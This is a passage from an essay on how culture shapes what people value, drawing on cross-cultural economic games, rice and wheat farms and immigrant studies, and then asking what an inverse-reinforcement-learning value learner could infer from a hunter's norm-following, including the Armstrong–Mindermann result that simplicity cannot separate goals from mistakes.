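The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In the three societies that played it, the Orma of Kenya gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. Few or none gave nothing, the most common choice among students. So fear of refusal doesn't explain all of their generosity, but it may explain some of the differences between societies. In the ultimatum game the Orma had offered 44% and the Tsimane 37%, and that gap disappeared when nobody could refuse.

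Refusals are better evidence about ends than offers are, because a responder doesn't have to guess what anyone will do next. She can take the money or leave both players with nothing, and if she cared only about money she would take it. Hadza responders refused 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or less, while the Machiguenga refused 1 of 10. The Quichua refused none, even though more than half of the offers they received were 30% or lower. These people appear to differ in how much they want to reject a stingy offer, or to punish the person who made it. Beliefs about the game don't easily explain the difference, except that the Hadza may have had more doubts about whether their choices would stay secret.

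The games may also have reminded players of particular customs. The Orma immediately compared the common-pot game to the *harambee*, a collection among households to build a school or a road, in which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma did contribute more in that game, but they didn't make larger offers in the ultimatum game. They seem to have followed a rule for village collections rather than a general wish to be generous. They may have valued the rule itself, or only used it as a guide in an unfamiliar situation.

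### Markets and religion

Group membership accounted for about 12% of the variation in individual offers across the 15 societies. Age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not consistently predict offers after the researchers controlled for group membership. To explain why societies differed, the field researchers ranked the societies they studied against one another by how much people relied on markets and by how much they gained from cooperating outside the family. The cooperation ranking and a combined index of markets, settlement size and political complexity together explained 47% of the variation among the societies' average offers.

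In their 2010 study, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich and colleagues measured societies' reliance on markets, rather than ranking it, by recording the share of people's calories that came from bought food. In societies where people bought more of their food, they divided money more equally. Followers of a world religion were also fairer on some measures, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers.

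These correlations fit the idea that norms of fair dealing spread along with trade and religion, but they don't show that people came to value fairness for its own sake. People who trade with strangers may just have learned that strangers can be trusted. A Christian or Muslim who divides the money fairly because God is watching may want the same things as someone without such a god, and differ only in belief. Fair-minded communities may also find it easier to trade, and in the first study Henrich and colleagues could not establish whether trade led to fairness or fairness led to trade.

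The first study gives little sign that people become fair through their own experience of trading. If they did, those who traded most should make the highest offers. But in six societies, wage workers made offers much like everyone else's, and only among the Orma did they clearly offer more. People in Tsimane villages near the market town were no more generous than those in distant ones. If markets do change how people treat strangers, they seem to do so mostly through something a community shares.

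### Villages of the same people

Members of a community share local conditions as well as norms, including their water, their neighbours and their prospects of meeting again. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) argued that earlier studies had confused culture with such conditions, because they mostly sampled a single community from each society. They studied 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. In a game where villagers could contribute money to a common pot, about 4% of the variation in contributions was between villages. Lamba and Mace considered this comparable to the 12% between whole societies in the ultimatum game, and concluded that local conditions drive cooperation.

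Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, replied that eight of the 15 sites in their first round and 11 of the 16 in their second included more than one community. They also split the second-round variation into differences between societies and differences between communities within a society. The second round included a game in which an onlooker could pay to punish an unfair proposer.

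| Measure | Between societies | Between communities of the same society |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: amount given | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Game with an onlooker: amount offered | 10% | 4.3% |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer a responder accepts | 29.5% | 1.8% |
| Game with an onlooker: lowest offer an onlooker accepts | 37.9% | 2.8% |

The remaining variation is between individuals in the same community. On every measure, societies differed more than communities within a society did. So Lamba and Mace's 4% is about what we would expect among communities within one society, and it doesn't imply that differences between societies are equally small.

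In an extended version of the reply, Henrich and colleagues object that Lamba and Mace compared different games. Among the Tsimane, 27% of the variation in the common-pot game was between villages, but only 13% in the ultimatum game. The difference between games supports their objection. But the ultimatum result also supports Lamba and Mace, because Tsimane villages share a language and a way of life, yet they differed about as much as whole societies did in the first round.

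Lamba and Mace's evidence about which conditions matter is weaker. They tested dozens of variables, and those that predicted how much money people contributed, such as age, were different from those that predicted behaviour in a second test with salt. With so many variables, some will seem to matter by chance.

Other studies give better reason to think that people respond to present incentives. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less. People who will have the same neighbours next month have more reason to share with them today, whatever they value. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2015) used games to study cooperation in 36 villages in south-western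 China. Villagers cooperated less with one another where both men and women tended to stay in their home communities. This may be because people who never leave have to compete with each other for land.

Groups in the same environment can differ in what they cooperate on. *Culture-gene coevolution, large-scale cooperation and the shaping of human social psychology* (Chudek, Zhao and Henrich) describes groups that work together only in war and fishing, while their neighbours just downstream work together only in building houses and holding rituals.

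Henrich and colleagues' theory allows norms, self-interest and kinship all to affect a decision, and allows the norms themselves to adapt to local conditions. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with differences in behaviour, since almost any pattern would be consistent with it. *Altruism and morality* (2025) makes a similar objection to explaining choices by utility. Nobody can observe utility, so an economist can always find a utility function that fits what people did, and the fit is not evidence of their motives. If the Aché give half, an economist can attribute it to a taste for equality, a fear of awkwardness or a wish to look good to the visiting researcher.

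### When children begin to follow local norms

If children learn the differences between societies, those differences should grow as children get older. House and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in eight societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. Participants decided whether to give something up to benefit another person. In each society, adults' choices matched what other members judged to be right.

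The researchers also told children that a particular choice was the right one. This affected children's choices more as they reached middle childhood, in much the same way in all eight societies. At about the same age, children's ordinary choices began to differ between societies. Children will therefore tell a puppet that it is doing something wrong at age three, several years before they will give something up to do what their own society considers right.

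The timing is some evidence against a genetic explanation. Inherited differences in generosity could also appear in middle childhood, but it would be a coincidence if they appeared just as children began to respond to norms they had just been told about. The study does less to rule out incentives. An eight-year-old may be better than a four-year-old at working out what adults want from her. She may also have learned that people who ignore rules get into trouble, so she may follow them even when an experimenter says nobody will mind.

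### Farmers whom the state assigned to rice or wheat

Traditional rice paddies needed about twice as much labour as wheat, and farmers who shared an irrigation system often had to flood and drain their fields together, as *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores potentially linked to agriculture* explains. According to one theory, this made rice-growing peoples more collectivistic, meaning they put more weight on close ties and the duties that go with them. People in rice-growing southern China do seem more collectivistic than people in the wheat-growing north, but the regions also differ in climate, history and, to some extent, genes.

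Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, studied two state farms that the Chinese government founded in the 1950s, 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. One was low enough to irrigate from the Yellow River and grew rice, while most of the other was too high and grew wheat. The government came close to running an experiment when it sent veterans, ordinary citizens and urban youth to the farms with little regard for their experience. It sent almost equal numbers of young people from Zhejiang, a rice-growing province, to each farm. Of the 234 farmers in the study, only one was born in a mainly rice-growing province.

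The farmers did three tasks. In the first, they drew circles for themselves and their relatives. Wheat farmers drew themselves larger, compared with their relatives, than rice farmers did. In the second, they chose which two of three things belonged together, such as a rabbit, a carrot and a cat. Rice farmers more often chose the pair with a practical connection, such as the rabbit and the carrot. In the third, they imagined doing business with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and said how much they would pay to reward or punish that person. Rice farmers favoured the friend more, mainly because they punished the dishonest stranger more harshly.

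Belonging to the rice farm correlated with these results at 0.15 to 0.18, so it accounted for about 2% to 3% of the variation among the farmers. In the imagined business deals, the gap between the farms was about half the gap earlier researchers had found between students in the United States and Singapore.

The assignment largely rules out a genetic explanation, but it doesn't rule out present incentives. The rice farmers still depended on their neighbours when they took the tests. The rice farm was short of water, so it moved about a third of its farmers to dry crops each year. Talhelm and Dong found that those farmers gave much the same answers as the ones growing rice, and they infer that the difference doesn't depend on recent experience. But a farmer who will return to the paddies next year with the same people has good reason to stay on good terms with them.

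The study compared only two farms, so any other difference between them could also have produced the results. The difference in how farmers grouped objects appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and mothers' education. Grouping a rabbit with a carrot is also a habit of thought, not a value. Only the questions about business deals come close to measuring what farmers value, and a farmer who punishes a dishonest stranger severely may value loyalty or may believe that strangers who cheat once will cheat again.

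### The daughters of immigrants

Migrants' children grow up with different incentives than their parents did. In *Culture: An Empirical Investigation of Beliefs, Work, and Fertility*, Fernández and Fogli (2009) used the 1970 United States census to study American-born women aged 30 to 40 whose parents came from abroad. Women whose parents came from countries where more women had worked in 1950 tended to work more themselves, and those whose parents came from countries with larger families had more children.

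These women all faced the same American employers, schools and laws, wherever their parents had been born. Fernández and Fogli also considered whether differences in skills or useful contacts could explain the pattern, and found that neither was likely. The study therefore rules out incentives better than the farm study does, but not entirely. The pattern was stronger among ethnic groups whose members tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. Perhaps those women learned their parents' norms more thoroughly, or had more neighbours who would gossip about a mother with a job.

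The daughters also inherited their parents' genes, but genes probably don't explain much of the difference in paid work, since the share of women with jobs has changed greatly within a generation or two in many countries. A study of children adopted from abroad by American parents would be a better test, because they would have the ancestry without the upbringing.

The census recorded whether women worked but not why, so the differences between them may reflect inherited beliefs about facts rather than inherited values. Fernández and Fogli describe what the women inherited as beliefs about the role of women. One woman may stay at home because she wants to be a traditional mother, and another because her own mother taught her that children suffer when their mothers work. The second might take a job if she saw convincing evidence that children do just as well when their mothers work.

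### How much of the difference is in what people want

No single study addresses all three alternatives, but each alternative has trouble explaining at least one result. Genes can't easily explain the difference between the two farms, American incentives can't easily explain why immigrants' daughters differed, and beliefs about responders can't explain why Hadza responders refused money that the Quichua would have taken. One could still explain each result without any change in ends, but each would need a different explanation. Culture has therefore probably changed some of what people want, though these results don't show whether people value a particular norm or generally want to do what their group approves of.

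The size of the effect seems to depend on the kind of choice. In the second round of games, differences between societies accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in dictator gifts. Genes, beliefs about secrecy and memories of local customs could all contribute to that tenth, so internalized ends probably account for less. Differences between societies accounted for about 30% of the variation in the lowest offer responders would accept, and 38% for onlookers. Internalized norms could therefore explain more of the difference in punishing than in giving, which fits the models in which internalization evolved most easily when norms promoted punishment. The share for ultimatum offers was 23.5%, but these offers reflect both generosity and fear of refusal, and nobody has managed to separate the two.

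These percentages describe differences between societies, and culture's total influence on values could be larger or smaller. If every society taught its children not to steal, and every child came to value honesty for its own sake, the norm would add nothing to the differences between societies. Members of one society can also internalize the same norm to different degrees. In the games, this appears as variation between individuals, as do the effects of a player's passing mood or misunderstanding of the rules.

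## Whether culture sets people's goals or serves goals they already have

A Hadza responder who refuses a low offer and a Quichua responder who accepts one may both want the same things, such as food, safety and their neighbours' respect. Perhaps people who accept too little get a reputation for being easy to cheat among the Hadza but not among the Quichua. Each responder would then have learned a local way of getting what everybody wants, and might carry the habit into an anonymous game. On this view, genes supply most human goals, and culture consists of the tools, beliefs and rules that people keep because they seem to serve those goals.

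Manvir Singh develops this view into a theory of how culture changes in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture*. Singh argues that people judge practices and beliefs mainly by how useful they seem, keep the ones that seem best, and pass them on to others who do the same.

### Keeping what seems to work

A mother wants her baby to sleep, so she tries a song she invented or heard from someone else. If the baby settles, she sings it again, and other parents may pick it up and change it. After many rounds of this, lullabies in distant societies are similarly soft and slow, although nobody planned the resemblance. Players also change the rules of games to suit what they want. Dubourg and Fitouchi (2022) point out that street football players often do without goalkeepers because the game is more fun that way, and they doubt that anyone would slavishly copy rules that made a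 sport boring.

Singh calls this selection subjective because it depends on what people want and on what they believe will get it for them. Hunters can see whether a spear kills a deer, but the benefit of boiling water is much harder to see because illness takes days to appear and some people who drink dirty water stay well. Boiling therefore often fails to catch on, while rain magic catches on even though it doesn't work. Rainmakers in Song dynasty China used lizards because they look like dragons, which the Chinese had long connected with rain, and this inherited belief made the practice look effective.

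In this theory, goals form a hierarchy. The top goals are food, sex, status, security and information, which natural selection shaped people to want. People adopt lower goals as means to these, such as finding a stick to knock down mangoes. Culture can add lower goals without limit. When mines in seventeenth-century Europe filled with water, people needed a way to drain them, and an early steam engine was one result. A mine owner who wanted a pump had a goal that no forager ever had, but he wanted the pump for his mine, and the mine for wealth. The hunter's wish to give away four portions would be another lower goal.

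### Why distant societies invent the same things

The anthropologist Robin Fox imagined a new society on a remote island whose founders had no cultural traditions. He expected their descendants to have marriage, myths, initiation rites and ways of settling disputes within a few generations of acquiring a language. Singh agrees, and thinks this would happen because people share goals and ways of judging what works. The nearest thing to a real case may be the Andaman Islanders, who apparently lived in genetic isolation for many thousands of years and had shamans, marriage, dance music and rites of passage. But Singh's claim that they had first lost much of their culture and then rebuilt it is speculative.

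Shamans, who enter unusual states of mind to deal with spirits for clients, appeared in more than 90% of a sample of 47 societies. People badly want some control over illness and weather, and they will try a doubtful remedy when the stakes are high. Clients go to whichever specialist seems most powerful, so specialists compete to seem unlike ordinary people, for example by fasting or going into trances. In field experiments among the Mentawai of Indonesia, participants inferred supernatural power from a shaman's self-denial. This explanation doesn't require shamans to cure anyone or make their group stronger.

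Justice systems are a better test for a theory of norms. In northern Somalia, groups of up to several thousand members shared the compensation for a killing, so each member might pay almost nothing. This satisfied the victim's relatives and reduced the danger of a feud, but it was a poor deterrent. Many cultural evolutionists think that punishment exists to deter people from breaking rules. Singh instead infers that people often design procedures like the Somali one to restore cooperation between the two sides, but he allows that other justice systems may have developed to deter.

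Inmates in American prisons have designed gang norms within living memory. Before the 1950s, they belonged to loose cliques and could join several at once. In 1957, young Mexican American inmates at one California prison formed a gang to defend themselves, with exclusive membership for life. It came to dominate the prison and robbed non-members, and other inmates then founded gangs with similar rules. Inmates wanted safety before gangs existed, and they adopted rules that seemed likely to provide it. The history doesn't show whether a man who had been in a gang for 20 years still regarded loyalty as a means to safety.

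### Whose goals a norm serves

A custom can serve someone's goals without serving those of the person who keeps it, so a related approach starts with the people who produce culture. The pleasure of listening to Mozart explains why audiences like the music, but not why composers and performers train for thousands of hours. They must also gain something, such as money, status or mates. Sometimes producers and consumers both benefit. Members of Indonesian rotating credit associations, who pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it, make weekly meetings compulsory because this helps them monitor one another. In other cases only the producer benefits, as when a cult leader extracts money and labour from members.

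Proponents of this approach suggest that even strict sexual norms may benefit some of the women they restrict, by making men less likely to desert their families. They note that some women support such norms. But women who would suffer for objecting have a reason to voice support, so their support is weak evidence that they benefit. It is also easy to think of a benefit for almost anyone who upholds a norm, so such explanations are unconvincing unless they predict something else.

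Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, assume that people try to get others to behave in ways that benefit them, and that some people are better at enforcing their wishes. They predict that rules will favour the powerful, but less so when power is more equal or when the powerful share everyone else's interests. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages treated all lineages as equals, and villagers there owed their headmen no tribute. In networks with ranked lineages, a villager unrelated to the chief had to hand over an upper hind leg whenever he killed a four-footed animal. Captains of merchant ships could legally use force on their crews and ruled as autocrats, while pirates owned their ships in common and had more democratic rules.

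Singh and colleagues argue against models like Boyd and Richerson's, in which punishment can sustain any norm. In those models, everyone can punish and loses the same amount by doing so, and nobody's decision to punish depends on whether they personally gain from the norm. Singh and colleagues say real enforcers care about what they are enforcing. A chief will insist that people give him the hind leg of an animal, but he has little reason to insist that they bury it. If so, self-interest has already narrowed the range of norms before groups begin to compete.

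### The case against cultural group selection

Singh argues that a harmful belief can survive competition between groups if it appeals to everyone. Suppose belief in witches weakens any group that holds it. If people everywhere find witches a convincing explanation for misfortune, there will be no group of unbelievers to outcompete the others, and if one did arise, it might not be able to keep the belief out. Singh also cites the New Guinea estimate of how slowly norms spread through the break-up of groups. Norms spread faster when people copy successful neighbours, but those people must first decide that the norm would serve their own goals, so Singh counts this as subjective selection.

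Powerful people can also block norms that would help their group. According to a history that Singh and colleagues cite, Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories because they feared that peasants gathered in towns could organize against them more easily.

Singh's experimental evidence comes from chains of participants who build paper planes or baskets for carrying rice, each learning from those who came before. The planes fly farther over time because people judge each design and keep the better ones. This is good evidence about how people get better at reaching a goal, but it provides little evidence about whether culture sets their goals, since the experimenter told everyone at the start what the plane was for.

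The dispute is partly over whether selection among groups or among individuals explains cultural change. Jordan and Rand (2016) argue that researchers associate cultural evolution with group selection only by historical accident, and that selection among individuals can drive cultural change just as it drives genetic change. Singh and colleagues accept that both occur. They give the example of Shang Yang, a statesman in the ancient Chinese state of Qin, whose reforms strengthened a rising class of landlords against the old aristocracy. The reforms also let Qin mobilize far more of its resources, and it went on to conquer its neighbours and unify China. The landlords' interests help explain why Qin adopted the reforms, which then spread through conquest to people who had never asked for them.

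One of the 27 commentaries on Singh's theory published in July 2026 makes the same point more generally. It praises the theory but warns against presenting it as an alternative to selection between groups, because people's choices may be what produces the differences that group selection acts on. The prison gangs fit this description well. Inmates chose rules for their own safety, and gangs with effective rules then outcompeted looser cliques. Singh acknowledges that subjective selection seems to have fuelled cultural group selection in that case.

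The same commentary raises the worry that the theory is circular. If people keep whatever seems useful to them, and the only sign that a custom seems useful is that they keep it, nothing could show the theory to be wrong. Singh answers that an explanation has to name the goal in advance. Researchers can then check whether people who have that goal adopt the custom more often than people who don't, and whether they drop it when something else seems to work better.

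### Do norms change the goals themselves?

Other commentators question the assumption that people already have their goals when they judge a custom. According to one commentary, social norms affect which goals people maintain or suppress, and change what they consider desirable. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* goes further. It argues that goals themselves are culturally constructed, pass from person to person and build on one another over time, and that a fixed psychological hierarchy can't explain this.

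Singh can accept much of this, because the theory already allows culture to create any number of lower goals. A boy who wants to become a great drummer has learned that goal from others, but he may want it to gain status. The objection succeeds only if some learned goals stop depending on higher ones.

There are two reasons to think that some do. The first is that people appear to experience reward at several levels of a task, for completing a step as well as for reaching the final outcome, according to research Singh cites. If completing a step is rewarding, conditioned reinforcement could gradually make the step an end in itself. The rats in the sugar water experiment kept a lower goal of this kind after losing the higher one.

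The second reason is that "status" explains very little until we know what earns it. A young man may win respect in one place by giving away meat and in another by stealing cattle. Genes may have supplied the wish for respect in both places, but local norms determine nearly everything he does about it. Neither the experiments on internalization nor the theory of subjective selection settles whether he also comes to want the giving or the stealing for its own sake.

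Some cultural change may involve no judgement of usefulness. Heintz and Nettle (2026), in *Language is a super-attractor*, accept that speakers' goals explain many features of language, but argue that others result from how people learn and perceive speech, without intention or conscious choice. Children might similarly pick up how loudly to talk, or how close to stand, before they have any goal the habit could serve. Another commentator gives moral progress as a counterexample, since people have extended moral concern to outsiders and abandoned cruel punishments, apparently against their own interests. A defender of Singh could reply that compassion is an evolved motive too, and that campaigners persuaded others that the old punishments were failing. But the defender would also have to explain why compassion had so little effect on punishment for so long.

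In a published response, Singh observes that most commentators supported paying attention to goals and to how people evaluate customs, and wanted more about power and influence. Singh thinks many of their objections reflect larger disagreements over how to study culture scientifically.

### Meat in the dark and meat on the fire

Subjective selection offers a simple explanation for the hunter in daylight. Meat spoils and luck varies, so everyone in the camp benefits from a rule that makes lucky hunters share. Each person wants the others to follow it, and nobody is powerful enough to be exempt. Like the genetic explanations, the theory does less to explain why the number is four.

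Fear of a spirit could also explain the hunter's gift in the dark, which looked like a sign that he had internalized the norm. The Mentawai believe in a water spirit, Sikameinan, that watches over food-sharing, one of the few kinds of cooperation that their ordinary system of justice doesn't cover. Suppose the hunter believes that a similar spirit might make him ill for not sharing, and thinks illness would be as bad as his neighbours' anger, which he valued at −20. If he keeps all ten portions and the chance of punishment is p, his expected payoff is 10 − 20p. If he gives away four, he has six left. He should therefore give whenever he thinks the chance of punishment is more than one in five, even if he doesn't care about the norm itself.

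His neighbours have a reason to tell him about the spirit even if they are unsure it exists. Researchers disagree about whether belief in punishing gods makes people more cooperative, but people commonly think it does. Singh argues that this perception is enough to keep the belief going, because everyone would like everyone else to hold it. In support, Singh cites findings that people who trust others less are more likely to endorse such beliefs.

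The imaginary camp where fear of sanctions keeps every hunter burning four portions is a harder case. Singh would first look for someone who gains from the burning, or thinks he does. People may believe that the smoke brings rain, or a priest may owe his position to the ceremony. If there is no such person, hunters of roughly equal power should eventually agree to stop. People do sometimes redesign their rules like this. When colonial control receded on the island of Ambae in Vanuatu, the men of one village drew up new laws by asking what was most likely to cause conflict and what the penalties should be.

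Chudek, Zhao and Henrich doubt that deliberate design matters much, because people are usually bad at foreseeing the results of complex processes. That is a good objection when the question is how a marriage rule will affect a society in 100 years. But hunters whose norm is to burn meat need little foresight to see that unburnt meat is edible. They may not know that the others are also tired of burning it, and a man who asks could look as though he is planning to cheat. A useless norm could therefore last a long time even if everyone would vote against it in a secret ballot.

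Many norms that seem to serve nobody actually serve someone other than the person giving something up. Food taboos in several societies reserve choice foods for older men. Suppose a camp has six men under 40 and three over, and each younger man gives the elders one choice cut of meat a month. Each elder receives two extra cuts a month. A man who starts at 20 will have given up 240 cuts by the time he is 40, and he must live to 50 to get them back. He has good reason to resent the taboo at 20 and to defend it at 39, when he is about to start benefiting, even if what he wants hasn't changed.

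The elders would be even better off if the young men came to think that eating the cuts was wrong, since nobody would have to watch them. People do try to control others' behaviour by changing what they care about. Parents appeal to right and wrong as well as using rewards and punishments, and the leaders of the French Third Republic set up secular primary schools partly to turn children into good republicans. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to internalize some rules, but set this aside because such motivation often follows enforcement. A motive that develops after enforcement is no less real. The elders could teach a young man the taboo because it served them, and he could still end up wanting to keep it for its own sake.

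Subjective selection can therefore explain why a norm exists even when a particular person follows it because they have internalized it. The two explanations conflict only if people continue to treat the norm as a means to some other goal.

### Observations that could tell them apart

Some changes leave a norm in place but remove a person's reason to follow it as a means to another goal. The hunter's behaviour after such a change would be better evidence of whether he values the norm for its own sake than his behaviour before it.

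| What changes | If sharing is only a means | If sharing has become an end |
|---|---|---|
| He can store meat for bad weeks | He shares less | He goes on sharing, though perhaps less |
| He stops believing in the spirit | He keeps the meat when nobody can see | He still leaves portions in the dark |
| His neighbours lose the power to punish him | He soon stops | He continues, and objects when others stop |

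Evidence on food storage mostly favours the view that culture serves goals people already have. When foragers begin to store food, communal rights to it tend to give way to private property. Singh and colleagues explain that families with their own stores depend less on their neighbours' goodwill. The Tsimane of Bolivia look like an exception, since their sharing norms were not weaker where involvement in markets was greater. Singh and colleagues reply that markets didn't protect Tsimane families from the usual risks, and sometimes added new ones. That may be true, but a lasting attachment to sharing would produce the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find families whom markets had made secure and see whether they still shared.

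Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, the institutions that limited warfare broke down after young men obtained shotguns and M16 rifles in the 1990s. If those young men had valued restraint for its own sake, better weapons alone should not have changed their minds. But a few armed men can start a war that most people think is wrong, so the breakdown doesn't show that most Enga had kept the peace only out of fear. Enga leaders have since been restoring order, partly through coordinated units that respond to violence and partly through the church and the socialization of the young.

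## What a value learner can tell from norm-following behaviour

When guns reached the Enga, observers could see who still kept the old restraints. A value learner would often have to judge people's motives without such a change. Suppose a machine meant to help the hunter has seen him leave four of his ten portions at his neighbours' hearths. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain this behaviour, and at least four would. The hunter may be avoiding sanctions, or he may have internalized the norm. He may be pursuing fitness, if angry neighbours would make it harder for him to raise children. The machine could even treat his culture as the agent, with the spread of the norm as its goal and the hunter as one of its means.

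### One gift in the dark

To compare these explanations, the machine needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. A common one is

chance of sharing = 1/(1 + e^(−net reward))

where the net reward is what sharing brings minus what it costs. At a net reward of 0 the hunter shares half the time, and the chance approaches 1 as the reward grows. Researchers describe someone who chooses this way as noisily rational, because he usually takes the better option and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

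Each portion is worth 1 to the hunter, so he loses 4 by sharing. Suppose avoiding sanctions is worth 5 to him when people are watching and nothing when they aren't, while following an internalized norm is worth 5 in both cases.

| Why he shares | Chance of sharing when watched | Chance of sharing when unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| He fears sanctions | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| He has internalized the norm | 0.73 | 0.73 |

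Gifts in daylight can't separate the two explanations, but one gift in the dark is about 40 times as likely if he has internalized the norm than if he acts from fear (0.731/0.018). If the machine started at odds of nine to one against internalization, it should now favour it by about 4.5 to 1. A night when he keeps everything favours fear by less than 4 to 1, because a man who has internalized the norm also keeps the meat 27% of the time.

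If the hunter is pursuing fitness, and his neighbours' anger would reduce it by 5 units, we would predict the same behaviour as if he were acting out of fear. The gift in the dark is therefore evidence against fitness being his own goal, though selection may still have made him fond of sharing.

The figure of 40 depends on how noisy the hunter's choices are. If net rewards had half as much influence on him, the gift would favour internalization by only about 5 to 1, and if they had twice as much, by about 2,600 to 1. The figure also depends on his beliefs, since he may think a spirit is watching, as in the Mentawai example. If the machine allows a one-in-ten chance that a fearful hunter believes this, the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a general problem, since behaviour may not settle what an agent believes about the world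 or what its rewards are. A hunter who knows the machine is there is also no longer alone, because the machine is a possible witness.

A machine that mostly observes people in public is penalised little for getting such cases wrong. In a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A machine that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly.

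### Whether the hunter or his culture is the agent

The gift in the dark does not rule out culture as the agent. Suppose each gift adds 5 to the norm's prospects of spreading, even when nobody saw the giver, because the family that finds the meat learns that people still share, and the lost meat subtracts 4, because a hungrier man raises and teaches fewer children. Culture's net reward is then 1 by day and by night, and the predicted chance of sharing is 0.73 both times. The internalization hypothesis predicts the same chances, so observing more gifts would not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses.

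Even a case where the two rewards differ may not show which one explains the hunter's behaviour. If he were the last of his people, the norm could no longer spread, and a culture that controlled each of his acts would have him stop sharing. But if culture is an agent at all, it works by giving people lasting habits and wishes, which may continue after they stop helping the norm, much as the taste for sugar has outlived its usefulness. If he still left gifts at an empty hearth, either reward could therefore explain it.

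*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is roughly a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right counts as an agent because it will learn to go left if experimenters move the cheese. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not count, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

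Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

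The hunter passes the test by himself in many respects, since he may keep the meat when his children are hungry. But in following the sharing norm, he may be more like the thermostat. If sharing began to harm his camp, he might still give four portions all his life. In that case only the larger system would adapt, over generations, as the camp dropped the custom or lost out to camps without it.

Culture often adapts poorly, though. Sanctions can preserve wasteful norms, and competition between groups may take centuries to replace them. When elders change a rule because they dislike its effects, it is the elders rather than culture who are adapting. The case for treating culture as a separate agent is therefore weaker than the case for treating the hunter as one, although observing his sharing is not enough to settle whether culture is an agent.

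Other theories also allow more than one answer. According to *Agents and Devices* (2018), an observer can describe any physical system either as an agent pursuing goals or as a device responding mechanically, and the probability of each description depends partly on the observer's background beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) allows several consistent interpretations of the same system as an agent. *Hierarchical Agency*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, and argues that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of such systems.

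The choice would affect what the machine does. If it took the reward to be the hunter's, it might help him carry meat to his neighbours. If it took the reward to be culture's, it might persuade other camps to adopt the custom, which the hunter may not care about. Which reward the machine should serve is a separate question.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Even if the machine treats the hunter as the agent, it still needs a model of how well he pursues his goals. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An explanation fits when p(R) = π, where π is the person's behaviour in every situation.

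"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. Some strange explanations therefore fit a hunter's sharing perfectly.

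| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep the norm, and also to eat meat | He usually chooses what he wants more |
| To break the norm, and also to go without meat | He usually chooses what he wants less |
| Nothing | He follows fixed habits |
| To do whatever he in fact does at each moment | He always chooses what he wants most |

In the second explanation, sharing has a net reward of −1 for him, but he tends to choose the worse option. His chance of sharing is again 0.73. The same reversal predicts the same behaviour in every other situation, so observing his private gifts cannot rule out this explanation.

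More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows what the hunter would do in every situation. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a learner with a similar advantage. It can put people in any simulated environment and give them false memories of their lives. One commenter objects that different experiences would turn someone into a different person with different values. If the machine gave the hunter memories of growing up in a two-portion camp, he might value giving two, and the machine would have to decide which upbringing to count.

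Mindermann and Armstrong show that a value learner can't rely on simplicity, as scientists often do, to find the right explanation of someone's behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and "he wants nothing and follows fixed habits" contains little else, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

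A sensible explanation also has to identify and measure people's mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that such details make sensible explanations more complex than the strange ones, but present this as a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

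A machine that knew nothing about the reward function it was meant to serve could do a lot of harm. Whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. But people do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine would need some too.

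Such assumptions may vary with culture. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An engineer who thinks that nobody would sensibly give away food when no one is watching might build a machine that treats the hunter's gift as a mistake, while another engineer's machine might treat it as the best evidence of what the hunter values.

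### Assumptions that help

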